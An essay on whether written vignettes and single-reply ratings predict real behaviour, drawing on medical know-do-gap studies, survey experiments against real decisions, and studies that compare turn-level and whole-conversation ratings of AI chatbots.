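Researchers in medical education distinguish competence, which is what a doctor can do, from performance, which is what the doctor does in day-to-day work. Rethans and colleagues proposed the "Cambridge Model", in which performance depends on competence, individual influences such as health and relationships, and system influences such as facilities and time. A written case, or vignette, measures competence fairly directly because it removes most of the individual and system influences.

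Time pressure is the most obvious thing a written case removes. The Dutch doctors spent 56 minutes on the four cases in the exam and 39 minutes in their surgeries. But a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation. Providers in Delhi's public clinics spent about three minutes less with each patient than private providers did, and a difference of 1.6 minutes remained after Das and Hammer accounted for the number of patients seen per hour.

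Das and Hammer attribute much of the remaining difference to incentives. Public providers, who receive a salary whether or not they examine anyone, tended to leave out things they should have done. Private providers need the patient to come back, and they tended to prescribe too much. One popular private provider, whom Das and Hammer call Dr. S., knew that international guidelines recommend only rehydration salts for a child with diarrhoea, but prescribed other drugs anyway because a mother sent home with only salt and sugar would go to another doctor next time.

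*What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of this kind in a randomized trial with more than 2,000 providers in 253 Indian towns. Actors posed as the parent of a two-year-old with diarrhoea. When the actor expressed no preference, 28% of providers prescribed or dispensed oral rehydration salts, compared with 55% when the actor asked for them. To remove the profit motive, some actors said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, but this made no difference on average. Free supplies of the salts raised their use by 7 percentage points.

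The providers believed that only 18% of their patients wanted the salts, although households named the salts as their preferred treatment more often than any other. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this misperception explains 42% of the failure to prescribe them, while lack of stock explains 6% and financial incentives explain 5%. Dr. S. was probably right that providers try to please patients, but many providers seem to be wrong about what patients want. A provider answering a vignette has no actual patient to please, so vignettes can't detect this mistake.

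Practice also requires doctors to get the facts from the patient. *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?*, an experiment in Senegal, links misdiagnosis to providers' inability to take a patient's history. Vignettes vary in how well they test this skill. The Ethiopian vignette mentioned the child's fever in its opening lines, so providers didn't need to ask about it. Das and Hammer made providers ask for each fact, but the answers were clear and scripted, and providers could assume that the "patient" would follow every instruction. Of the things that practice adds, this one applies most directly to language models, as a trial of chatbots used by the public will show.

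None of this fully explains why the American doctors had no know-do gap. They were well trained and worked in better-equipped clinics than most providers in Bihar, but the Dutch doctors were also well trained, and they scored 17 points lower in their clinics than on the exam. The Dutch exam also encouraged doctors to take their time, which would have widened the gap. The difference that seems most likely to explain this is that many of the American doctors realized some patients were actors, while the Dutch doctors never did.

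### Whether vignettes can still rank doctors or track changes

A supporter of vignettes can accept that vignette scores misstate the absolute quality of care and reply that a health ministry only needs to know which providers are better, or whether its providers are improving. Peabody and colleagues recommended vignettes particularly for comparing quality within and between sites, and thought they might be useful for evaluating interventions over time.

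The Delhi results partly support the reply. The fifth of providers with the highest vignette scores asked real patients 4.35 questions on average, against 2.59 for the lowest fifth. But the differences were much smaller with real patients than in the vignettes. A provider one standard deviation more competent was 26% more likely to ask about fever in the sore-throat vignette and only 4% more likely to ask a real patient. A small difference between two providers' vignette scores would therefore be a poor guide to how their practice differs. In Bihar, practitioners who knew more about diarrhoea asked the actor more questions about it, but Mohanan and colleagues found no sign that they were less likely to prescribe harmful drugs.

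The most direct test compares what the same doctors did with the same case. Hammer, Das and Mohpal (2016), in *The "Know-Do" gap in primary medical care*, sent actors to rural providers in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh and later gave the providers vignettes of the same health problems. These are the results for providers with a medical degree:

| Treatment described in the vignette | Number of cases | Actor treated correctly |
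|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 25 (22%) |
| Over-treatment | 237 | 42 (18%) |
| Incorrect | 14 | 1 (7%) |

Doctors who gave the right answer were only four points more likely to treat the actor correctly than those who described over-treatment, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this size. The relation was stronger among providers without a medical degree, for whom Hammer and colleagues estimated roughly four points more correct treatment for every ten points more correct knowledge.

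Vignette rankings are least reliable when the providers work under different incentives. The least competent fifth of private providers in Delhi spent 4.2 minutes with each patient, while the most competent fifth of public providers spent 3.3. Das and Hammer concluded in *Money for Nothing* that under-qualified private doctors knew less than better-qualified public ones but gave better care on average. The reversal is clearer for effort than for the choice of drugs, because private providers also prescribed more antibiotics. Still, the reversal violates Prentice's condition, which requires that the type of clinic add no information about practice once a doctor's vignette score is known. A vignette may be adequate for comparing two groups of doctors in similar clinics, roughly as Peabody's team did, but badly wrong for comparing a public clinic with a private one.

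Tracking changes in practice with written cases is harder still, because a programme can improve knowledge without improving practice much. Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing*, studied how often providers gave antibiotics to children with diarrhoea and no sign of bacterial infection. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, 70% of providers prescribed them to the actors, including 62% of those whose vignette answers showed they knew not to. Half of the providers gave the wrong answer in the vignette. A training course that corrected all of them would raise the share of right answers from 50% to 100% but reduce over-prescribing by only 6 percentage points, to about 64%.

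Vignettes can also miss a real improvement. When actors asked for rehydration salts, the share of providers who supplied them nearly doubled, although the providers had received no training. A campaign that persuaded real parents to ask for the salts might have a similar effect, but vignettes given before and after it could show no change.

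## Stated choices against real choices in surveys, hiring and moral dilemmas

Survey researchers use vignettes mainly to find out what sways people's decisions. They describe imaginary job applicants, flats or immigrants, vary the details at random, and work out how much each detail changes the answers. They might find, for example, that a foreign name lowers the chance of an interview by 7 percentage points. A survey can measure these effects correctly and still give the wrong figure for how often people say yes, and the reverse can happen too.

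The doctor in the medical studies was like an AI model under test, while a survey respondent who reads two written profiles and picks one is more like the judge who rates the model's responses. For AI ratings, an effect is how much a feature of a response, such as its length or accuracy, changes the votes. Arena's style control estimates effects of this kind.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

The best evidence in favour of stated choices comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, then accepted or rejected them one at a time in a secret ballot. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) treated these votes as a natural experiment, a situation that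 works like an experiment although nobody set it up for research. Because they knew what the leaflets told voters, they could estimate how much each fact affected the vote. Origin mattered by far the most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points, and age, sex and years in the country made almost no difference.

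In 2014, the team showed invented applicants, described by the same seven facts, to 1,979 citizens of municipalities that had held such votes. The main results cover respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in those decisions. The team randomly assigned each respondent to one of five designs, and each respondent completed ten tasks. The profiles appeared as a paragraph or a table, one at a time or in pairs. Respondents accepted or rejected each applicant, except in one design, where they had to choose one of two. The team later gave this forced choice to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

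Each error below is the difference, in percentage points, between one of 21 effects in the survey and the same effect in the real votes. The correlation measures how well the survey's effects predicted each real applicant's share of "no" votes.

| Survey design | Average error | Largest error | Correlation with real votes | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two profiles in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.44 | 56% |
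| Two profiles in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.34 | not possible |
| Two paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.29 | 63% |
| One profile in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.29 | 70% |
| One paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.26 | 72% |
| Two profiles in a table, choose one (university sample) | 7 | 28 | 0.13 | not possible |

The best design reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The single-paragraph design looked most like the real leaflet but found no statistically reliable effect of origin. Its average error was still only 4 points because most of the 21 true effects were close to zero. For the same reason, the average errors make every design look more accurate than it is.

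The correlations are a harder test. If the predictions and the vote shares follow roughly normal distributions, the best survey's correlation of 0.44 means that it would put about 35% of pairs of applicants in the wrong order. A formula fitted to the real votes reached 0.58, or about 30% of pairs, so the best survey came fairly close to the best prediction possible from the facts on the leaflets. With the single paragraph, the share rises to about 42%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

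Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired designs did better because respondents made more effort. Someone who accepts every applicant provides no information about which facts matter, and enough such respondents will shrink every effect towards zero. Respondents who saw pairs accepted everyone less often. They also spent about 60% more time on the task, without complaining more about its length or difficulty. All the evidence supports this explanation, though the study was not designed to prove it.

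The Swiss results suggest that people read more carefully when they have two things to compare, which is good news for pairwise ratings of AI responses. The best design showed two profiles together and asked for a separate verdict on each, which differs slightly from Arena's design. The forced choice is closer to an ordinary pairwise vote, and it exaggerated the advantage of applicants born in Switzerland by 21 points. Arena's "both are bad" button recovers some of the information that a forced choice loses.

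The choice of judges mattered even more than the design. The university sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants and a 10-point penalty for Germans, whom real voters had barely penalized. A company that wants to know what accountants will think of a model should be wary of ratings by students or by visitors to a website for AI enthusiasts.

None of the designs predicted how many applicants would fail. The best one implied 21%, but the real figure was 37%. The forced choice came closer only because its rejection rate is always 50%, whoever the applicants are. Like a Bradley-Terry score, it doesn't show whether either option is acceptable.

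The real decision was also a snapshot judgment, because a Swiss voter read a short profile, voted once and might never meet the applicant. The study therefore shows that one snapshot judgment can predict another, even on a divisive subject and after more than ten years. To test whether such judgments predict outcomes, researchers would have had to follow the new citizens and check whether the voters had chosen well.

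### An email to the wrong person

In *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, Petzold and Wolbring (2019) compared stated and real choices within one group of people. They recruited 280 students in Mannheim, Germany, and sent a randomly chosen half of them an email obviously meant for someone else. It told a man with a German or an Arabic name that he had won a scholarship and had a month to accept it. The other students saw screenshots of such emails in a survey and rated how likely they would be to alert the sender.

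In the survey, 66.5% of respondents said they would definitely reply. Only 37.9% of the students who received the email replied, though a spam filter may have caught some of the emails. The value of the scholarship mattered in both groups. Students who received the email were 20 percentage points more likely to reply if it offered €897 a month than if it offered €100 a month for books. The recipient's name made no significant difference in either group.

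Petzold and Wolbring conclude that such surveys can show researchers the direction and relative size of effects, but not how often people will act. The evidence on direction and relative size is thin. With 140 real emails, the estimated penalty for an Arabic name was 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 9, so the experiment could easily have missed a penalty of 15 points. The agreement between the two groups comes mostly from one effect, the value of the scholarship.

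### The same employers, eight weeks later

A much larger German study found the opposite pattern. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent one fictitious application to each of 3,002 employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which of them invited the applicant to an interview or a test. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to complete a survey, without revealing that the earlier application was part of a study. The 480 employers who completed it each judged eight applicants from a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate that closely resembled those sent earlier. They then saw all eight applicants together and chose whom to invite.

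| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of applicants invited | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7 points | none |
| Effect of having dropped out of college | +3 points (could be chance) | −5 points |

The survey's average was nearly right, but its estimates of both effects were wrong. The gap in averages was probably wider than 5 points for comparable applicants, because the survey included some applicants with a lower school certificate, whom employers invited less often.

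The survey's errors don't seem to come only from social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. That bias could explain the missing effect of a Turkish name, because ethnic discrimination in hiring is illegal and few employers would want to admit to it. Forster and Neugebauer therefore also tested college dropout, which employers may openly take into account, and the survey got its effect wrong too. The survey was no more accurate among employers who scored low on a questionnaire about giving flattering descriptions of themselves, or among those who spent longest on each applicant. Excluding employers who had received the application but not answered the survey didn't help either.

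Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may work better for actions that take little effort, such as forwarding an email, than for an interview that takes a firm's time and money. This seems plausible to me for the overall number of invitations, but it doesn't explain why employers slightly favoured dropouts in practice and marked them down in the survey. Their result also agrees with earlier hiring research they cite by Pager and Quillian, who found that employers who said they were open to hiring former offenders did not act accordingly when such applicants approached them.

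### Land disputes in rural China

The gap between stated and real choices also seems to depend on how demanding the action is. *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data* (Whiting and Ma, 2020) surveyed 1,897 rural residents in three Chinese provinces, using vignettes about land disputes and questions about what people had done in disputes of their own. Responses to the vignettes substantially overstated how often people take legal action, and the gap was widest for the most demanding steps, petitioning the government and going to court.

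The vignettes also gave the wrong effects. Political connections and legal knowledge might each make a villager more likely to take action, but the estimated effects of both differed significantly between the vignettes and the real disputes. Whiting and Ma's comparison is less controlled than the German ones, because nobody assigned the real disputes at random. If officials avoid taking land from well-connected families, for example, the connected villagers who do end up in a dispute may be unusual. Such differences between people could explain some of the gap between the vignettes and real behavior.

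### Mice, money and electric shocks

Research on moral dilemmas tests whether people do what they say they would do, so the person answering again corresponds to the AI model. Most of this research uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley-style dilemma in person. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a room with two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered shocks. Another 83 students read a description of the same scene and said what they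 would do.

Among the students who read the description, 34% said they would leave the button alone, but only 16% of those in the room did so. Both groups had answered ten hypothetical dilemmas beforehand. Among those who read the description, students who had favoured sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no relation. For students in the room, the odds ratio was 1.35, and that relation could easily be due to chance. The earlier answers of the students in the room did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

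Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the sample was too small to settle the question. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio in the real dilemma, which includes the 2.14 from the hypothetical version.

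It is also unclear how far the students believed the choice was real. Afterwards, they reported being 55% certain, on average, that no shock would come. Only 12 were completely certain, most felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. But a student who half suspects a trick is partly answering a hypothetical question, much as the American doctors who recognised an actor were partly taking a test. The difference between what people say they would do and what they do may therefore be larger than the experiment found.

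Later experiments used real consequences. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants decided whether two people or a third person would receive a real, painful electric shock. According to the paper, answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" the real choices. But Bostyn, who worked on the paper, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for the magazine Psyche.

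*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the people on the tracks in trolley problems with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical versions four to five years earlier, and their answers helped to predict who would consistently choose to destroy the fewest bonuses. That is an impressively long time for stated choices to remain predictive, although the stakes were tiny. However, people who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were less likely than others to minimise harm consistently in the hypothetical problems, but more likely to do so when the bonuses were real. A person's hypothetical answers can therefore help to predict their real choices even when a researcher would draw the wrong conclusion from those answers about what drives the choices.

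Weak correlations in this field need not mean that people are inconsistent. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review, describes the evidence on predicting behaviour as "rather mixed" and points out that many studies observed only one choice on each side. A single choice is a noisy measure of a person's disposition. If two dispositions have a true correlation of 0.5, and each measure has a reliability of 0.3 (the share of its variation that isn't noise), the correlation that researchers can expect to see is

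0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.15

AI testers can reduce this problem by running the same model hundreds of times on each side of the comparison, which is hardly possible in an experiment with a person and a cage of mice.

Repeating a choice raises a different problem when the person remembers what happened the first time. Participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second. This is compatible with two thirds of people repeating their choice. If 80% of people chose one option in each round and their two choices were unrelated, 32% would switch. Of all the results on stated choices, this one bears most directly on long conversations, because the options were identical both times and only the history had changed.

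### When stated choices hold up

To explain why stated choices matched real ones in some earlier comparisons but not in others, Petzold and Wolbring propose that stated choices are a valid guide if few social norms apply to the behaviour, or if following the norm takes little sacrifice. Surveys predicted well how people choose a home or buy a used car, but failed for keeping found property and for hiring former offenders, where giving the respectable answer in a survey takes no sacrifice but acting on it may. The rule also fits an experiment in *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), in which people were more willing to hurt someone for profit when the money and the pain were real.

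The Swiss votes are hard to fit to this rule. Petzold and Wolbring place them among the decisions with few norms, but Hainmueller and colleagues considered them a hard test because respondents might hide their prejudices, and the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin. The second view is more convincing. The survey probably succeeded because the real decision was so similar to the stated one. Both groups had the same few facts, made a single choice and had nothing further to do.

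The condition with the strongest support is therefore that the stated and real choices share a format. "Format" here has to mean what the decision involves rather than how the page looks, because the survey design that most resembled the leaflet was among the worst at predicting real choices. Rating a single response does not share a format with a multi-turn interaction, in which the user makes a new decision after every reply. It is much closer to asking a single question and reading the answer once.

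Similar stakes also matter, judging by the Chinese villagers who were more willing to sue in a survey than in real life. People who vote on AI responses lose nothing if they choose the worse one. The stakes are about as low in real use when someone asks for a limerick, but not when an agent is about to pay the staff. Most long agent tasks fail this condition, because people delegate them to get something done. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias, and some of their corrections for it may also work for AI ratings.

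AI ratings probably meet the condition of low social desirability, at least for the people who rate. Votes are anonymous, and few people feel ashamed of preferring one explanation of a spreadsheet to another. But a rater might vote for blunt criticism of an essay because it seems proper, yet prefer a model that praises their own essays. Models that answer moral vignettes are a separate case, since developers train them to give acceptable answers.

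The remaining condition is the kind of claim being drawn from the stated choices. Claims about relative effects held up in Switzerland and, more tentatively, in Mannheim, but claims about levels failed in both places. Relative claims can also fail, as they did for the German employers and the Chinese villagers. Whether a multi-turn interaction meets this condition depends on what the reader of a rating wants to know. Someone asking only which of two models users will prefer needs a relative claim, but a buyer asking how often an agent will get the payroll right needs a level, and none of these surveys could be relied on for levels.

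## Rating studies: single turns, whole conversations, onlookers and participants

Researchers can keep the AI models the same and change only what the rater sees, or whether the rater took part in the conversation, which is hard to do when studying doctors or employers. If the models rank in the same order on single replies and on whole conversations, that is evidence in favour of snapshot judgments. The evidence is limited because most of these studies compare one rating with another, and two ratings can agree while both are poor guides to whether the model did the task correctly.

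### Five ways to rate the same chatbots

The standard comparison, which predates ChatGPT, is *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022). Paid workers compared BlenderBot 3B, a Facebook chatbot, with three closely related models: one that gave shorter replies, one about thirty times smaller, and one with no training on conversations. In each chat, the worker made small talk while playing an assigned character, and each side wrote six messages.

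Workers rated the bots in five ways. Some chatted with a single bot, marked each reply as it arrived and then scored the whole conversation out of five, which gave two of the measures. Others chatted with two bots that each proposed a reply to every message, and chose one of the replies. A third group read two finished conversations and picked the better speaker. In the fifth method, workers did the same with conversations that each bot had held with itself.

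The table shows how often BlenderBot 3B won when the question was which bot the worker would prefer for a long conversation. It leaves out the bots' conversations with themselves.

| How the other bot differed | Two bots, each turn | Two bots, whole conversation | One bot, each turn | One bot, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
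| No training on conversations | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was the most sensitive for all three pairs. Workers noticed the difference in length mainly when they saw both bots side by side. Turn-by-turn choices were by far the best way to detect the bot without conversational training, whose replies often made little sense in context. But they showed no difference between the large and small models.

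Smith and colleagues had no outcome to check these results against. They expected BlenderBot 3B to be better and treated a method as more sensitive if it favoured that bot more strongly. If workers like long replies, the 74% and 77% in the first row partly measure that bias. The turn-by-turn figures for two bots are also higher because Smith and colleagues counted the share of conversations in which BlenderBot 3B won most of the turns, ignoring the first. With every vote counted equally, the figures fall to 63%, 48% and 80%.

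The first turn was a poor predictor of later results. BlenderBot 3B's win rates were usually close to 50% in the opening exchanges and rose later. Against the smaller model, it did very badly on the first reply, apparently because it was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello", so rating only first replies would have favored the smaller model.

In the turn-by-turn contest between two bots, the reply that the worker chose became part of the conversation, and both bots continued from it. A bot therefore never had to deal with the consequences of its losing replies, and much of its conversation history came from its rival. This design removes one of the main differences between a conversation and a series of separate replies, which is that a bot has to continue from whatever it said earlier.

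The workers who rated one bot at a time provide better evidence that ratings of single replies predict ratings of whole conversations. Their average marks for single replies put the four bots in nearly the same order as their scores for whole conversations. On each of Smith and colleagues' three questions, at most one of the six pairs of bots changed places. But the same worker gave both ratings within minutes, and the final score depended more on later replies than on early ones, so some of the agreement may come from workers remembering the marks they had just given.

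### Seven assistants and a simulated user

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a much newer study, offers the strongest support for rating single responses. It took 1,000 real users' requests to a Chinese AI assistant, drawn from sessions in which the user had complained. Seven current assistants replied to each request, and a reward model trained on real users' choices compared the replies in pairs. A simulated user then continued each conversation until it was satisfied or gave up, and the same reward model compared the whole conversations.

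| Assistant | Rank by single replies | Rank by whole conversations | Problems resolved | Conversations abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 2 | 2 | 41.4% | 1.9% |
| Hunyuan-3 | 3 | 5 | 38.7% | 2.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 4 | 34.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 | 37.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 7 | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 6 | 30.7% | 1.9% |

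Hong and colleagues report Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau but gives more weight to large changes of rank. The ranking of assistants by single replies had a correlation of 0.821 with the ranking by whole conversations and 0.857 with the ranking by share of problems resolved. Of the 21 pairs of assistants, 17 had the same order in the single-reply and whole-conversation rankings, and 18 had the same order in the single-reply and resolution rankings.

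These are good results, but they come from only seven assistants, so the 95% confidence interval around the 0.821 runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1. The same reward model also judged both the replies and the conversations, so a bias toward one assistant's style would raise both of its ranks. The resolution figures avoid this problem because they come from the simulated user, but their accuracy depends on how closely it imitates a real one. The order at the top, where most buyers look, was also less stable than the correlation suggests. Qwen3.7-Max ranked first on single replies but third on problems resolved, about four points behind DeepSeek-v4-pro, a gap that chance could just about explain.

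Resolution and abandonment were almost unrelated across the seven assistants, with a correlation of 0.106. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because six of the assistants had similar abandonment rates, between 1.6% and 2.2%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved an average share of problems but was abandoned by more than twice as many users as any other assistant. It ended two thirds of its first replies with a routine offer to continue, and its simulated users tended to leave early, some satisfied and some not. Hong and colleagues caution that this may come from the rule the simulated user follows to decide when to stop.

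In the abandoned conversations, the replies were clear enough but weren't solving the user's problem, which a reader of single replies could miss. By the end, the simulated users' rating of progress towards their goal had dropped to between 1.3 and 1.7 out of 5, but their rating of how easy the replies were to follow never fell below 3.

### Why right answers are an easier target

Pairwise ratings can rank models in nearly the same order as accuracy does when each question has one correct answer. Remeli and Hardt took five sets of questions with known answers and had between 10 and 27 models answer each set in free text. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared two answers at a time and picked the one it was more confident was correct, without seeing the official answer. The accuracy scores came from the models' answers to the original questions, some of which were multiple-choice. On four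 of the sets, which included graduate-level science and school mathematics, the ranking from the judge's choices had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy, and the two rankings put 6% to 9% of pairs of models in opposite orders.

The fifth set, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions, and the judge could answer only 4.9% of them itself. Yet when it compared two models' answers directly, its choices put just 20% of model pairs in the wrong order. When Remeli and Hardt asked it to mark each answer right or wrong separately, its marks put 38% in the wrong order. A weak judge can therefore often tell which of two models is more accurate without knowing how accurate either is.

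But accuracy on a closed question is easier to predict than the result of an interaction. Each vote and accuracy score concerns single answers, with no earlier replies and no later consequences. Of the theory's three sources of error, only facts the judge doesn't know can still cause errors here, and SimpleQA shows that they do. In a conversation, the rated reply is one of several causes of the outcome, and many of the others come from the user.

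The agreement also depends partly on a clue unrelated to knowledge. In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet the more accurate model tended to win. Remeli and Hardt traced much of this to "echo", in which a model keeps going after its final answer and repeats itself. In an experiment on such pairs, adding echo to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. Less accurate models echo more, so penalizing echo improves the ranking. But training a model to stop on time would also gain it votes without making it more accurate.

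### When benchmarks fail to predict votes

In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) found much weaker agreement for models that take spoken questions. They paid 484 people to ask six systems whatever they would ask a voice assistant, and collected 7,500 votes between pairs of written replies. They also tested the systems on twenty existing speech benchmarks. No benchmark had a Kendall's tau above 0.33 with the votes. With six systems, a tau of 0.33 means putting 10 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the votes. A regression that combined the benchmarks, after dropping those that largely duplicated others, explained 30% of the variation in preferences. They contrast this with text models, for which they cite correlations above 0.8 between popular benchmarks and Chatbot Arena votes.

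Each vote compared two replies to a single question, with no further conversation, although the paper calls the voting "interactive". The study therefore tested whether fixed benchmarks predict people's judgments of single replies. It provides no evidence on whether those judgments predict how a model behaves over a whole conversation.

Remeli and Hardt's result was so much better partly because the votes and the accuracy scores in their experiment came from the same sets of questions. The speech benchmarks tested skills such as detecting sarcasm or recognising an accent, while half of the spoken questions that Li, Held and colleagues sampled asked for information. The participants' favourite system transcribed the question and passed the text to a small language model, so it had no information about tone of voice. One of the two benchmarks that did help to predict votes tested whether systems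 could guess the speaker's age, and every system did worse than chance on it. The choice of systems may also have weakened the correlations, because Li, Held and colleagues had picked the six that did best on the benchmarks, and similar systems are harder to rank. Two measures agree when they cover the same work, so there is reason to doubt that votes on short factual questions will rank models correctly for a week of accounting.

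### Clinicians who agreed on the last reply but not on each turn

Some testers try to get closer to real conversations by having people rate every turn. This works only if the raters agree. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 718 conversations in which a user discloses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, each with a checklist of what a good reply should do. Three clinicians then checked AI replies to 75 of these cases. They agreed fairly well on whether the final reply met each item, with a kappa of 0.64.

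The same clinicians also rated 492 individual AI turns, saying whether each was safe and whether they would be willing to send it. Their agreement on these ratings was barely better than chance, with kappas of about 0.03 and 0.05. Rein and colleagues had hoped to measure how models deteriorate over a conversation but withdrew that analysis.

The question also changed, so the drop from 0.64 to 0.03 doesn't prove that single turns are impossible to judge. Each clinician had to choose a standard for answering "Is this turn safe?", whereas a checklist item covers something specific, such as whether the reply gives the number of a crisis line. Even on the checklists, clinicians agreed on 90% of the items about crisis resources but only 75% of those about recognising distress, where Rein and colleagues had not settled whether a reply must name the distress or may just act on it. Annotators in the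 study by Rahman and colleagues answered a precise question about single steps and agreed much more.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose two clinicians independently call 5% of turns unsafe. They will agree on 90.5% of turns, yet kappa will be 0. Rein and colleagues found a milder case in their checklists. Most replies avoided moralising, and clinicians agreed 86% of the time on whether a reply did so, but kappa was only 0.21. The turn ratings may have had the same problem. They would still be useless for finding the turn at which a conversation went wrong, because the clinicians in this example agree on unsafe turns no more often than chance.

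This matters for the performance-difference lemma, which divides the credit for an outcome among the turns. The lemma is exact, but a tester needs a reasonably reliable score for each turn to use it. An expert's general impression of safety may not be reliable enough, and specific questions are more promising.

Even with specific questions, researchers must choose which replies count. DistressBench gives credit only for the final reply. When its AI judges instead credited an item if any reply satisfied it, 202 of 1,500 verdicts changed, nearly all from fail to pass. The judges' agreement with the clinicians fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.61, but the clinicians had been told to grade the final reply, so the drop doesn't show which rule is better. Rein and colleagues also examined a sample of conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis but missed a recommended resource. In 21%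 of those with several turns, the model had pointed the user towards human help earlier but left it out of the last reply. Grading only the last reply counts this as an omission, even though the user might already know whom to contact.

### Onlookers and participants

In the study by Smith and colleagues, the workers who chose between replies turn by turn took part in the conversation, while those who compared two whole conversations only read them. This may explain the largest gap in the results. When asked which bot sounded more human, participants choosing turn by turn favoured the one trained on conversations in 93% of chats, but onlookers favoured it only 54% of the time, even though the other bot often talked nonsense. Smith and colleagues suspect that a senseless reply is more obvious to the person who receives it than to someone reading a transcript. Participants who scored one bot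 at the end of a chat favoured the trained bot 73% of the time, so both taking part and choosing turn by turn may have contributed to the 93% figure.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) built this distinction into a framework called HALIE, which separates the process from the final output, the user's view from a third party's, and quality from enjoyment or satisfaction. For example, people who used a model to answer quiz questions rated how helpful it was, while the researchers measured the accuracy of the answers. Across 1,015 sessions with four models on five tasks, the model that did worst alone sometimes did as well as the others, or better, when people worked with it. The models were from the GPT-3 era and needed more help from their users than current ones do.

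*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well onlookers can guess what participants want. Eleven people held 200 conversations with AI models on personal topics and chose between alternative replies at every turn. Three other people then read seven of the conversations and tried to predict the choices. They were right 50% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The pilot was tiny, and participants had written one of the three alternatives themselves, which the onlookers could not have known.

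Onlookers did better on everyday requests. For UXBench Pro, ten hired annotators judged 800 pairs of replies for which a real user's preference was known. They matched that preference 82.7% of the time on average. The pairs had passed a human review, which probably removed some of the confusing ones. General-purpose AI models, which often serve as judges, matched users only 55% to 65% of the time.

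Hong and colleagues then gave the AI judges a short profile of each user, including age group, education and how readily the user complained. All 19 judges improved on pairs that differed in style, by 10.7 points on average. On pairs that depended on recognising what the user needed, the profiles made no difference overall. So AI judges, at least, are limited as onlookers partly because they don't know the user's taste, and a short profile can supply some of that knowledge.

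Mood is harder for onlookers to judge. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions people reported during customer-service chats with the labels three onlookers gave the same messages. The onlookers sometimes labelled a message neutral when its writer reported annoyance, and they tended to mistake relief for gratitude. An onlooker who misses annoyance may overrate the reply that caused it.

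A model that judges single turns well doesn't necessarily judge whole conversations well. Lubrano and colleagues also had 11 AI models predict the participants' ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which reply a participant would choose, with 64.6% correct, but second worst at predicting how the participant would rate the other model's emotional skill over the whole conversation. Qwen 2.5 72B was worst at the first task and best at the second. A model that always guessed a typical rating could do well on the second task, so Qwen's result may not reflect much understanding. Still, a company that has checked its AI judge only against choices between single replies can't assume the judge will work on whole conversations.

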